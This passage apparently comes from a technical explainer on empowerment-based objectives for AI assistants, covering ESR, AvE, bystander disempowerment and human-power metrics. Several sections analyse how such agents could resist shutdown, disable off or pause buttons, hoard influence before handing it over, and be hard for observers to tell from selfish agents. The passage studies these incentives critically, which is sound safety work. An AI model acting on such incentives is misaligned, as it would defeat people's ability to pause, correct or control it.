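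With a cap of 2 bits, the agent in the closed room already earns the full bonus, so the bonus gives it no reason to fetch the key. The agent would still avoid traps and dead ends, where its empowerment is below 2 bits. But it would also still lose 2 bits at every step if it were switched off, so the cap doesn't change its reason to resist shutdown.

Capping the total bonus would help more with shutdown. If the bonus ended after the agent had earned 10 bits, the agent in the closed room could gain from delaying shutdown for at most five steps. Like a bonus that fades over time, the cap would not undo anything the agent had already done.

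A short horizon removes the agent's reason to pick up the key if the door is too far away, but it also removes the incentive to find out what the key opens. A short horizon isn't a reliable safeguard, since Mohamed and Rezende's agent looked only five steps ahead and still collected a key.

If faster learning is the only aim, rewarding changes in empowerment is better than either limit, because it leaves the best policy for the task unchanged. But the agent may still gather influence it doesn't need before it finds that policy.

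## Rewarding a person's influence instead of the agent's

Penalties and caps change how much an agent gains from its own influence. A designer can also leave the agent's influence out of the objective and reward it for increasing a person's. The reward is then the mutual information between the person's actions and future states,

$$I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t),$$

where $a^H_t$ is the person's action in state $s_t$ and $s^+$ is a later state. What the assistant does matters only if it changes how much difference the person's actions make.

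Suppose a person is in the closed room from earlier and the assistant has the key. Giving the person the key raises their empowerment from 2 bits to 4, so the assistant has a reason to do so even if it doesn't know where the person wants to go.

In most other work on AI assistants, the assistant tries to infer the person's goal from their behaviour and then helps them reach it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Vivek Myers and colleagues) points out that people may act against their own goals, not know what they want or change their minds. The assistant may therefore infer a slightly wrong goal and do harm by pursuing it. A human-empowerment objective avoids this inference, but the assistant still has to identify the person, know which actions they can take and predict what those actions will do.

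### A substitute for Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics (1942) require a robot to keep people from harm, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority. The laws are hard to program because a robot has no clear definition of words such as "harm". Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed three quantities that a robot could calculate instead.

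| Asimov's law | Quantity the robot tries to increase | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people from harm | Human empowerment | How much the person's actions can affect what the person senses |
| Obey people | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | How much the person's actions can affect what the robot senses |
| Protect itself | Robot empowerment | How much the robot's actions can affect what the robot senses |

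In one simulation, a person can't get past a laser beam, but a robot can block the beam with its body without being harmed. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, but only if the person is close enough to get past within the horizon. Human empowerment is low when the robot stands right next to the person and gets in the way. If the robot is far away, its exact position makes no difference, so human empowerment gives it no reason to come back.

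Salge and Polani added transfer empowerment to keep the robot within the person's reach. In another simulation, a safety system turns the robot off whenever it comes within a fixed distance of the person. The robot's own empowerment is zero in that zone, so an agent that maximised only its own influence would keep well away from it. Transfer empowerment is highest when the robot is in a ring around the person, because the person can then choose whether to turn it off by moving towards it or away.

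Transfer empowerment rewards a robot for responding predictably to a person, whether or not it obeys. A robot that always turns left when told to go right, and right when told to go left, gives the person 1 bit of influence over its direction, as much as an obedient robot does.

Asimov's laws also have a strict order, whereas in a weighted sum like the one that controlled the dungeon companion, a large loss of the robot's own influence can outweigh a small gain in the person's. Salge and Polani describe an experiment by Leu and colleagues in which a physical robot programmed to follow a person also tried to maintain its own empowerment. The robot avoided a narrow passage between itself and the person because going through would have restricted its movement.

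Salge and Polani don't present the three quantities as a complete ethics for robots. They warn that the horizon limits what human empowerment can protect. A robot might stop somebody from falling into a pit, but it would need a far longer horizon to accept a restriction that benefits people later, such as an environmental law.

### Keeping a person's options open

In *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment, 2020), Yuqing Du and colleagues added a measure of the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward and tested the approach with real users. In one illustration, a robot determines that opening two of the doors around a person would let that person reach more places.

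Exact empowerment takes too long to compute, so Du and colleagues used a proxy. According to Myers and colleagues, the program simulates random actions by the person and measures the variance of the resulting states. Variance can rank situations differently from empowerment. Suppose a person can stop at any of ten places on a line, numbered 0 to 9. If all are equally likely, the variance is 8.25 and the person's empowerment is 3.3 bits. If the person can instead reach only positions 0 and 10, each equally likely, the variance rises to 25 but empowerment falls to 1 bit.

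The method didn't beat an assistant that already knew the person's goal, and Du and colleagues recommend it mainly for cases where the goal is hard to infer. In a lunar-landing game, an assistant that weighted empowerment too heavily overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft near the ground can reach fewer places.

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques rewarded an assistant for the number of states another agent, the leader, could reach. Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) describes the results. The assistant opened a door for the leader and, if its horizon was long enough, moved aside so the leader could reach a large reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the tunnel, because the leader would have had fewer options inside. In a game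 of tag, assistants that maximised the leader's choices protected it better than assistants trained directly to protect it.

### Estimating a person's influence

The method that Myers and colleagues developed, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), uses the person's effective empowerment. It maximises

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s^+\mid s_t)\right],$$

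where $\pi_H$ is the person's policy and $\pi_R$ is the assistant's. Because the sum covers future steps, the assistant can spend a few steps moving a crate if the person will have more influence afterwards.

ESR estimates this influence in much the same way as EELMA, the method for language-model agents described earlier, by subtracting one contrastive score from another. The difference is that it has to separate the person's influence from the assistant's. It uses three neural networks:

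- $\phi(s,a^R,a^H)$ processes the current state, the assistant's action and the person's action.
- $\phi'(s,a^R)$ processes the same information without the person's action.
- $\psi(s^+)$ processes a later state.

The reward is the difference between the first two networks' scores for the later state that really followed:

$$r = \left[\phi(s,a^R,a^H)-\phi'(s,a^R)\right]^{\top}\psi(s^+) \approx \log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^R,a^H)}{P(s^+\mid s,a^R)} + c.$$

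Suppose a person at a fork is equally likely to step left or right, and each path leads to a different room. Seeing the step raises the probability of the correct room from 1/2 to 1, so the reward is 1 bit, ignoring the constant $c$. If a crate blocks the right-hand path, the person ends up in the left room whatever they do. Seeing their step then adds no information, so the reward is 0. The assistant can raise the reward to 1 bit by moving the crate.

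Both networks take the assistant's action as an input, so the assistant gets no credit for changes it makes alone. If the assistant carries the person into a room, both networks predict the result equally well and the reward is 0.

The constant $c$ comes from the training method. Myers and colleagues state that it doesn't affect which policy is best, which is true if every run has the same length. But if the assistant can end a run early, a positive constant rewards it for continuing and a negative one rewards it for stopping.

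A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the assistant on this reward while the program keeps updating the networks. The assistant has to observe the person's actions, which may be difficult outside a simulation. Myers and colleagues also warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations might find ways to earn reward without helping.

### The link to what people want

A person with a lot of influence may still fail to get what they want. Myers and colleagues proved the theorem linking the two that Song and colleagues later adapted for language-model agents. It models the person as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the person chooses better actions more often. A parameter $\beta$ sets how much more often, from random choice at 0 to nearly perfect choice at high values. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, then

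$$\mathcal{J} \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}},$$

where $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's discounted total reward, averaged over all the reward functions they might have, and $e$ is about 2.718.

Because of the square root, doubling the guaranteed reward takes four times as much effective empowerment. The guarantee also gets weaker as $\beta$ rises. High reward doesn't imply high effective empowerment, since somebody who always goes straight to the same favourite place may be completely satisfied with an effective empowerment of 0.

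The theorem assumes that goals are spread evenly, meaning that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely. Under this assumption, a person would be as likely to care about how dust settles on a shelf as about whether their home is on fire.

Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only an average over possible goals. Suppose a person wants to reach one of sixteen places, each equally likely to be their goal, and can currently reach four. The assistant can open the door to the other twelve, but doing so permanently blocks one of the original four. The share of possible goals the person can achieve rises from 25% to 94%, but if they wanted to reach the blocked place, they are worse off.

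### Results with simulated people

Myers and colleagues first tested ESR on a grid where a simulated person has to reach a goal and the assistant can move obstacles. With two obstacles, ESR and AvE eventually earned similar rewards, although ESR learned more slowly. In harder versions with up to ten obstacles, ESR earned much more, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

The second test used *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated person was a program trained to imitate human players. The table gives the average reward with each kind of assistant, including one that inferred the person's reward function.

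| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR earned the highest reward in all three kitchens, but the methods it was compared with were weak. The random assistant did better than AvE in every kitchen and about as well as reward inference or better. ESR's reward was 21% to 40% higher than the random assistant's.

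In one run, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. This made the person's choice of pot matter more. An assistant rewarded only for finishing dishes might have filled the other pot first.

Myers and colleagues didn't test the method with real people, and they describe cases where it could work against what somebody wants. For example, having a child leaves a couple with fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from becoming parents. Designers also have to choose whom to empower. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another (2025)* reports that helping one user can reduce a bystander's influence. Reversing the sign of the reward would produce a tool for weakening political opponents.

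### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Coding assistants often suggest a large block of code that starts well and then goes wrong because they have guessed what the programmer wants. The researchers trained an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

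The training program takes a finished piece of code and cuts it at a random point. A language model then estimates how likely each possible length of the remaining text is, given what comes before. The program keeps the longest continuation that satisfies

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{continuation}\mid\text{text so far}) < \eta,$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the probability the language model gives it and $\eta$ is a threshold. The assistant learns to produce that continuation and then stop.

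With $\eta$ at 0.32, the continuation must have a probability above about 0.80. Suppose the next four words of code have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.5. The first three together have a probability of 0.90, but adding the fourth reduces it to 0.45. The assistant therefore learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

The method is only loosely connected to empowerment. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the programmer's next choice, so predictable text gives the programmer little influence. Unpredictable text doesn't necessarily give them much either, since a variable's name can be hard to guess and have no effect on what the program does. The training signal also doesn't measure the programmer's influence on later events. The method relies on the assumption that the programmer will reach an important decision sooner if the assistant writes the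 obvious part.

Ellis and colleagues trained on 4,138 competitive programming problems, each with a solution attempted by the language model Gemma-3-27B-it. The same model played the programmer in the main simulated test of 554 problems. With small open models as assistants, the method raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over an assistant trained on ordinary continuations. It also did better on a score that deducts points for text the programmer had to read or write.

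They then ran a study with 18 people, each of whom worked on one of two Python problems. Participants spent 25 minutes without help and 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. The comparison assistant was the same model without the extra training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

| Measure | Empowerment assistant | Comparison assistant |
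|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The preference is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.015$ on a one-sided test), but the difference in relevance could easily be. The assistant's acceptance rate was higher partly because it made fewer suggestions. Participants accepted fewer suggestions from it in total, roughly 17 compared with roughly 21 from the comparison assistant.

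These results support training an assistant to interrupt less and stop sooner. They are weaker evidence for empowerment as an objective. People may simply prefer short, confident suggestions, and the study didn't compare the method with another assistant trained to be brief. Ellis and colleagues also tested only competitive programming, where the goal is fixed in advance and the programmer mainly chooses how to reach it.

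### Cannell's case for empowerment over values

Cannell argues that safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us". The argument depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with nearly every long-term goal. If that is true, an AI that increases people's power now also helps them pursue whatever they value later. An AI trained on today's values could lock in a mistake or preserve values that people would later have abandoned.

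Cannell presents the case as a choice between four possibilities, at least one of which must be true:

- Instrumental convergence fails in realistic environments.
- Approximate empowerment is not a useful motive for advanced AI.
- Advanced AI will not learn models of itself and others.
- The difference between altruistic and selfish AI comes down to whose empowerment it maximises.

Cannell considers the first three implausible. A planner powerful enough to be dangerous would already need to predict its own future options, and could use much of the same machinery to predict a person's. On this view, most technical objections to an AI that empowers people apply equally to one that empowers itself.

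The argument makes altruistic AI look about as feasible as selfish AI, but it doesn't include a way to make sure that a trained system has the altruistic objective. It also relies on power being a good substitute for what people want, and the main objection was to this assumption.

### Enjoyment and suffering as ends

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation, objected in a comment on the essay that "humans really do want to have fun, and not suffer", and that they want these things for their own sake, not as ways to gain power. An AI that valued only people's empowerment would therefore want different things for them than they want for themselves.

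A person in severe pain might want a drug that makes them sleep for ten hours. They have no influence while asleep, so an assistant rewarded only for the person's influence could refuse to provide it. It might agree if the pain kept them from acting or if sleep helped them recover. The suffering itself would not affect its decision in either case.

Byrnes develops the objection in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022). People gain power partly so that they can use it to get things such as friendship, beauty and fun, but the AI earns more reward if they keep it. Suppose somebody has a voucher for any one of sixteen holidays. They have 4 bits of influence over where they go until they use the voucher, and none afterwards. An assistant rewarded for their influence at every step would earn the most if they never booked a holiday. The assistant in the landing game hovered for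 the same reason.

An AI that maximised people's power might also try to change what they want. In one of Byrnes's examples, automatic contracts turn out to manage cooperation better than trust does. The AI might then remove people's feelings of trust and friendship, leaving them better at getting things done. Byrnes would still consider this a terrible outcome.

One of Cannell's replies is that human values came from evolution, which optimised for a simple objective, reproductive success. Cannell expects future people to keep a rich variety of values for similar reasons, and thinks much of what people enjoy serves their empowerment anyway. Byrnes answers that a powerful optimiser would look for the cases where enjoyment doesn't serve empowerment, and would choose empowerment. Enjoyment that arose through evolution also might not survive a different process of selection.

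Cannell also accepts that an AI maximising only long-term empowerment would always favour saving over spending. Cannell therefore proposes using a learned model of human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, which explains the "almost" in the essay's title. This answers part of the objection but gives up part of the original claim, because the AI now has to learn what people enjoy and what makes them suffer. Cannell thinks short-term values are much easier to model than long-term ones. Byrnes suspects that a good enough model of values would make the empowerment term unnecessary, since an AI that wanted people to flourish would empower them as a means to that end.

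The most concrete reply to the problem of an AI that never lets people use their power is to set a date at which their empowerment is measured. An AI that maximised the empowerment people had in 2048 would have no reason to control how they used it in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this would remove the problem. In the voucher example, an assistant rewarded only for the person's influence on 31 December would have no objection to a booking in January, but it would still have a reason to prevent one in December. Before the date, the AI might also change people in ways that raised their score. Cannell's answer is to define the people to empower conservatively, so that somebody the AI has altered too much no longer counts.

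### Whether the assistant still gains from its own influence

An assistant rewarded for a person's influence can't earn reward just by having influence itself, but its own influence may still help it to empower people. In an essay, Cannell says that altruistic agents would also seek power for themselves at first. Cannell expects the plans of altruistic and selfish AI to look very similar early on and to diverge later, at a point that depends on how far ahead each one plans.

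In the room and key example, the person has 2 bits, and the assistant can hand over a key that gives them 4. It could instead use that key to fetch a master key that opens 64 places, which would give the person 6 bits when it returned. Fetching the master key leaves the person with 2 bits for $k$ steps, but earns the assistant more reward if $\gamma^k$ is above 0.5. This holds for delays of up to 6 steps with a discount factor of 0.9, and up to 68 steps with a discount factor of 0.99.

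A selfish agent would also fetch the master key, but would keep it. Somebody watching would have trouble telling the selfish agent from the altruistic assistant until the assistant handed the key over, and a more patient assistant could take longer to do that.

The assistant earns the same reward whether it hands over the key or keeps it and opens the door whenever the person asks, because the person can reach all sixteen places and has 4 bits either way. But if the assistant is shut down, a person who depends on it drops back to 2 bits, while a person with their own key loses nothing. An assistant that keeps the key therefore has a reason to resist shutdown on the person's behalf.

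An off switch also counts as part of the person's influence. If they already have the key, being able to leave the assistant on or turn it off doubles their possible outcomes from 16 to 32, which raises their empowerment from 4 bits to 5. Disabling the switch would reduce the assistant's reward by 1 bit at every step. This is an improvement over rewarding the agent's own influence, which gives it a reason to disable the switch. But if the person can't turn the assistant back on, they lose this choice once they press the switch, so the assistant would have an incentive to keep the switch available but unused.

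This protection nearly disappears with effective empowerment, the version Myers and colleagues use. It counts only what the person actually does, and people rarely press an off switch. If they have a 1% chance of pressing it at a given step, the choice carries at most 0.08 bits. If they never press it, the assistant loses nothing by disabling it.

A designer can also put the agent's own influence back into the objective, as Salge and Polani did by including robot empowerment. Cannell expects an altruistic AI to need some motivation to increase its own influence at first, because it has to learn how to act before it can help anyone. Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would be a general power-seeking agent, but argue that their own method doesn't pose this risk. Their argument is reasonable for a program that only suggests code and then stops. An assistant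 with a long horizon and access to tools would have more opportunities to gather influence before passing any of it on.

Cannell suggests testing advanced AI in closed simulations designed to make altruistic and selfish plans diverge early, and using interpretability tools to examine its objective directly. Byrnes supports the simulations as an extra layer of protection, but warns that a system that behaves well in a simulation may not behave well in the real world.

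## How an assistant that maximises human influence can still disempower people

An assistant can pursue a human-empowerment objective exactly as its designer wrote it and still leave people worse off. It may increase one person's influence by reducing another's. It may also give a person more influence over things they don't care about while reducing their influence over things that matter to them.

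### People the assistant doesn't serve

Suppose two people are in the closed room, and an assistant that works for one of them has the only key. As before, the key is worth 2 bits, so the assistant gives it to its user. The assistant earns the same reward whether the user then holds the door open for the other person or locks them in.

Claire Yang and colleagues call this kind of loss bystander disempowerment. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, they define it by comparing the assistant with a reference assistant in the same surroundings:

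$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A).$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the assistant's policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference assistant's policy, and $J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over time with discounting. The assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is above zero.

$D_B$ depends on the choice of reference assistant, as penalties on side effects did. If the reference assistant would have left the key where the bystander could use it, the bystander loses 2 bits at every step, or 20 bits in total at a discount factor of 0.9. If the reference assistant would also have kept the key from the bystander, $D_B$ is 0, even though the bystander is just as stuck. The experiments used a randomly acting assistant as the reference.

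Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose influence. They define a trade-off as an action that raises the user's long-term influence and lowers the bystander's, both compared with the reference assistant. Suppose each trade-off costs the bystander at least 0.5 bits, and the assistant makes four more of them than the reference assistant would (after discounting). The bystander then ends up with less influence unless the assistant's other behaviour gains them at least 2 bits. The proof mostly adds up gains and losses, and it doesn't show how often trade-offs arise. But the condition depends on what the assistant chooses to do, not just on whether its surroundings offer opportunities for harm.

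### How often bystanders lost influence

To find out how common the problem is, the researchers generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walk to a goal square, score a point and get a new random goal. One version of the assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment without seeing anyone's goal. The other learned to help the user reach their goal. The paper calls this version goal inference, although it could see the user's goal.

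The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives could easily be due to chance in the first two rows but is statistically clear in the last two, so the choice of objective mattered more for the more capable assistants.

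These percentages count any loss, however small, so they don't show how much influence the bystanders lost. Estimation error alone could make an assistant with no real effect look harmful in about half of the layouts. The program also measured influence more crudely than the definition suggests. It tried each of a person's possible next moves, let everybody move at random for two more steps, and checked how well the first move predicted where the person ended up. The assistant's policy therefore affected the score only through the situations it created.

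Yang and colleagues examined some of the layouts with the largest losses. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. One that could also pull boxes arranged them to form a narrow gap and stood in it. In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so the bystander counted as disempowered even though this assistant had done nothing to them.

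### Why freezing the bystander helped one objective and not the other

For the assistant that knew the user's goal, the power to freeze the bystander raised the rate from 58% to 96%. This assistant froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, which freezing removed.

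For the empowerment-maximising assistant, the rate fell from 31% to 27%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The researchers' explanation is that this assistant calculates the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moves at random. It already allows for the bystander's movements, so it has less reason to stop them.

That explanation seems incomplete. Assuming that someone moves at random doesn't make them predictable, and in the earlier lamp example an unpredictable person gave the agent a reason to lock them out. Another possible explanation is that a frozen bystander can block the user's way for three steps, while one who can move may step aside. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it is weak evidence that empowerment objectives generally protect bystanders from interference.

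### Rewarding both people

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 other layouts, where people had to pick up a key before they could score at their goal. The assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 (96%) of them. This is far above the rates in the main experiment, which suggests the rate depends heavily on how the researchers generate the layouts.

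In those 106 layouts, an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less, which someone paying for a personal assistant may not accept. The sum gives both people equal weight, and the researchers see no objective way to choose the weights. The assistant would also have to know what actions are open to every bystander, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

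### A board of useless switches

An assistant that serves only one person can still give them the wrong kind of influence. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs a case where the assistant with the higher empowerment score makes every one of the person's goals unattainable.

A person stands in a hub surrounded by four rooms and wants to be in one of them. A board next to the person has seven switches, which do nothing except change position. At each of three steps, the person can head for a room, flip a switch or wait. The assistant can make the doors or the switches work, but not both.

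If the switches work, the person has eight distinguishable choices at each step, because they can flip one of the seven switches or leave the board as it is. Three steps allow $8^3 = 512$ different courses of events. If the doors work, the person can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hub throughout, which allows $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ courses of events.

| What works | Courses of events | Empowerment | Goals the person can attain |
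|---|---|---|---|
| The switches | 512 | 9 bits | None |
| The doors | 13 | 3.70 bits | All four |

An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment chooses the switches. It still chooses them if only the final state counts, as in the 2005 definition, because the switches can end up in 64 arrangements (6 bits) and the person in only five places (2.32 bits). Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

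The example is artificial, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that real environments resemble it, because people have few goals compared with the number of things that can vary. An assistant could score highly by giving someone a hundred settings to adjust while taking over the decision they wanted to make.

Effective empowerment gets this example right, provided the person keeps trying to reach the rooms. While the doors are blocked, nothing they do has any effect, so they score 0 bits. Once the doors work, they score 2 bits if all four goals are equally likely. But effective empowerment fails in another case.

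### Scrambled controls

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define goal revelation as the number of bits that an observer learns, on average, about which goal a person is pursuing by watching what happens. They prove that it lies between two other kinds of quantity:

$$B \;\le\; I(G;\xi) \;\le\; I(A\to\xi) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}.$$

$G$ is the person's goal, $\xi$ is the course of events, and $I(G;\xi)$ is goal revelation. The inequalities hold for the following reasons, starting from the right:

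- Empowerment, $\mathcal{E}$, is a maximum, so it is at least as large as the information the person's actions actually carry into events, $I(A\to\xi)$.
- A goal can affect events only through the person's actions, so events can't reveal more about the goal than the actions carry into them.
- If people reliably attain whichever goal they pursue, an observer can identify the goal by seeing which one they attained. A high rate of attainment therefore guarantees a minimum amount of goal revelation, $B$. (This last step assumes that the goals are equally likely and that no course of events satisfies two of them.)

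None of these guarantees works in the other direction. Suppose a remote control has one button for each of two goals. It does what the person wants 90% of the time, and otherwise it fails in the same way whichever button they pressed. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the goal from the outcome. If somebody swaps the wires, an observer who knows about the swap learns just as much, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But the person now never gets what they want, and the minimum that attainment guarantees falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

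Effective empowerment is also 0.9 bits for both remotes, because the person's choice of button has the same influence with each. The robot that always turned the opposite way is a simpler example of this weakness. A real person would soon learn to press the other button, but the proof assumes that they don't. The result is therefore more relevant to controls that are too complicated to relearn, or to an assistant that consistently misunderstands what people ask for.

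### How often the measures agree

Useless switches and swapped wires are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions that led to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was also a possible goal, which ruled out both of the failures above.

The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of goal revelation and a guaranteed minimum of 0.274 bits. The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and the state with the highest goal revelation also had the highest guaranteed minimum in 41.8%.

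The researchers compare this to a coin flip, but with 50 states to choose from, two unrelated measures would agree only 2% of the time. The disagreements between the measures were also usually small. The state with the highest guaranteed minimum was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. Empowerment may therefore be a reasonable guide when everything a person can influence matters to them. The danger arises in environments where some of what they can influence doesn't matter to them, and an assistant that maximises empowerment has a reason to create such environments.

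### Measuring whether people can attain their goals

Jobst Heitzig, who co-wrote that paper, had already helped develop a measure based on the range of goals that people could attain if they pursued them. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed rewarding an AI system according to this measure. The revised version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), calls it individual power.

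The calculation starts with a set of goals that a person might have, each of which is a condition that the world can satisfy. For each goal $g$, the AI calculates how likely the person would be to attain it if they tried. The result, $C_g(s)$, is 1 if the current state $s$ satisfies the goal and 0 if the interaction has ended without satisfying it. Otherwise,

$$C_g(s) = \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right],$$

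where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor. The AI doesn't try to guess which goal the person has. It does need a model of how they would behave if they had each one, including the mistakes they would make and what they would expect other people to do.

Individual power combines these values into one number:

$$I(s) = \log_2\sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

If a person can attain any of sixteen goals with certainty and negligible delay, they have 4 bits of power. The exponent $\zeta$ must be above 1, and Heitzig and Potham prefer 2, which favours reliability. With $\zeta = 2$, eight goals with an even chance each add up to $8\times(1/2)^2 = 2$, so they are worth 1 bit, the same as two certain goals. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, including that neither relabelling the goals nor adding an unattainable one should change a person's power.

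This measure gives the right answer for the board of switches. Suppose the possible goals are the four rooms and the hub. A person has $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits when the doors work. When only the switches work, they can only stay where they are, which is one goal, so they have 0 bits. Swapping the wires of the remote control also lowers their power, because they can then attain neither goal.

### Sharing power between people

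An AI that serves many people has to compare gains for some with losses for others. Heitzig and Potham combine the power of everyone present, $I_h$, into a single total:

$$P(s) = -\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

A larger $\xi$ gives more weight to the people with the least power. The table compares this total with an ordinary sum for a user and a bystander when $\xi = 1$.

| User's power | Bystander's power | Sum | $P$ |
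|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 bits | 2 bits | 5 | 1.42 |
| 6 bits | 1 bit | 7 | 0.96 |

An assistant that maximised the sum would choose the last row. One that maximised $P$ would choose the second, and would prefer even the first to the last. If both people start with 2 bits, no gain for the user can make up for the bystander losing one bit.

The 2025 paper sets $\xi$ at 1 to protect a person's "last binary choice". If two people each have 1 bit, reducing one of them to 0 always lowers $P$, however much the other gains. This protection doesn't extend to larger groups. If three people have 1 bit each, and one falls to 0 while the other two rise to 5, $P$ rises from −0.58 to −0.09. The 2026 paper proves that gains by $k$ others with 1 bit each can't outweigh the loss of one person's last bit if $k \le 2^{\xi}-1$. Protecting one person against gains by eight billion others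 would require $\xi$ to be about 33.

The AI also has to weigh power now against power later. In the simplest version of the 2026 objective, long-term power $L$ satisfies

$$2^{-L(s)} = 2^{-\eta P(s)} + \gamma_r\,\mathbb{E}\left[2^{-L(s')}\right].$$

Each step adds a penalty of $2^{-\eta P}$, where $P$ is people's power in bits, and the AI tries to keep the discounted total low. The penalty is high when people have little power. With $\eta$ at 1 and no discounting, two steps at 2 bits give a total of 0.5, while one step at 1 bit and another at 3 bits give 0.625. The AI therefore has a reason to avoid making people powerless for a while in order to give them more power later.

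Heitzig and Potham want the AI to choose actions that score higher on this objective more often, but not always, in case the formula omits an important part of what power means.

### Menus, confirmations and off switches

The researchers work out what such an AI would do in several simple situations. An AI that maximises empowerment would offer a person as many options as possible, but theirs would limit the menu because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. If $\beta$ measures how reliably a person picks the best option, the ideal number of options is

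$$k = \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}.$$

With $\beta$ at 3 and $\zeta$ at 2, this gives about 19 options. In the same model, a person with 19 options picks the one they want only 53% of the time. With five options they would succeed 83% of the time, but their power would be 1.8 bits instead of 2.4. Maximising power under this formula avoids enormous menus, but it still gives people more options even when they make many more mistakes as a result. A higher $\zeta$ would reduce the number of options.

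The AI would also ask people to confirm their instructions. Suppose a person makes a mistake 10% of the time and $\gamma_h$ is 0.99. The discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89 if the AI obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks for one confirmation and slightly less if it asks for two. It therefore asks once. (The 2025 paper gives the answer as twice.)

An AI that maximises human power may still disable its own off switch. In one example from Heitzig and Potham, the AI can disable a pause button and a button that destroys it. In most of the cases they consider, it disables the destroy button, because destroying the AI would permanently deprive people of its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, since having the button adds to a person's power, but it disables that button too if it expects people to pause it often or considers its help very valuable.

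In the paper's numerical illustration, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI keeps the pause button working if the chance of being paused at each step is below about 1 in 11. However, the proof raises the number of bits to a power, whereas the objective raises 2 to the number of bits. Under the objective's own formula, with $\xi$ and $\eta$ at 1, the threshold is roughly $1/(2^d-1)$, where $d$ is the number of bits that the AI's help adds. This is 1 in 3 if the AI adds 2 bits, but only about 1 in 1,000 if it adds 10, as in the illustration. A very helpful AI would therefore have a strong reason to resist even a temporary pause.

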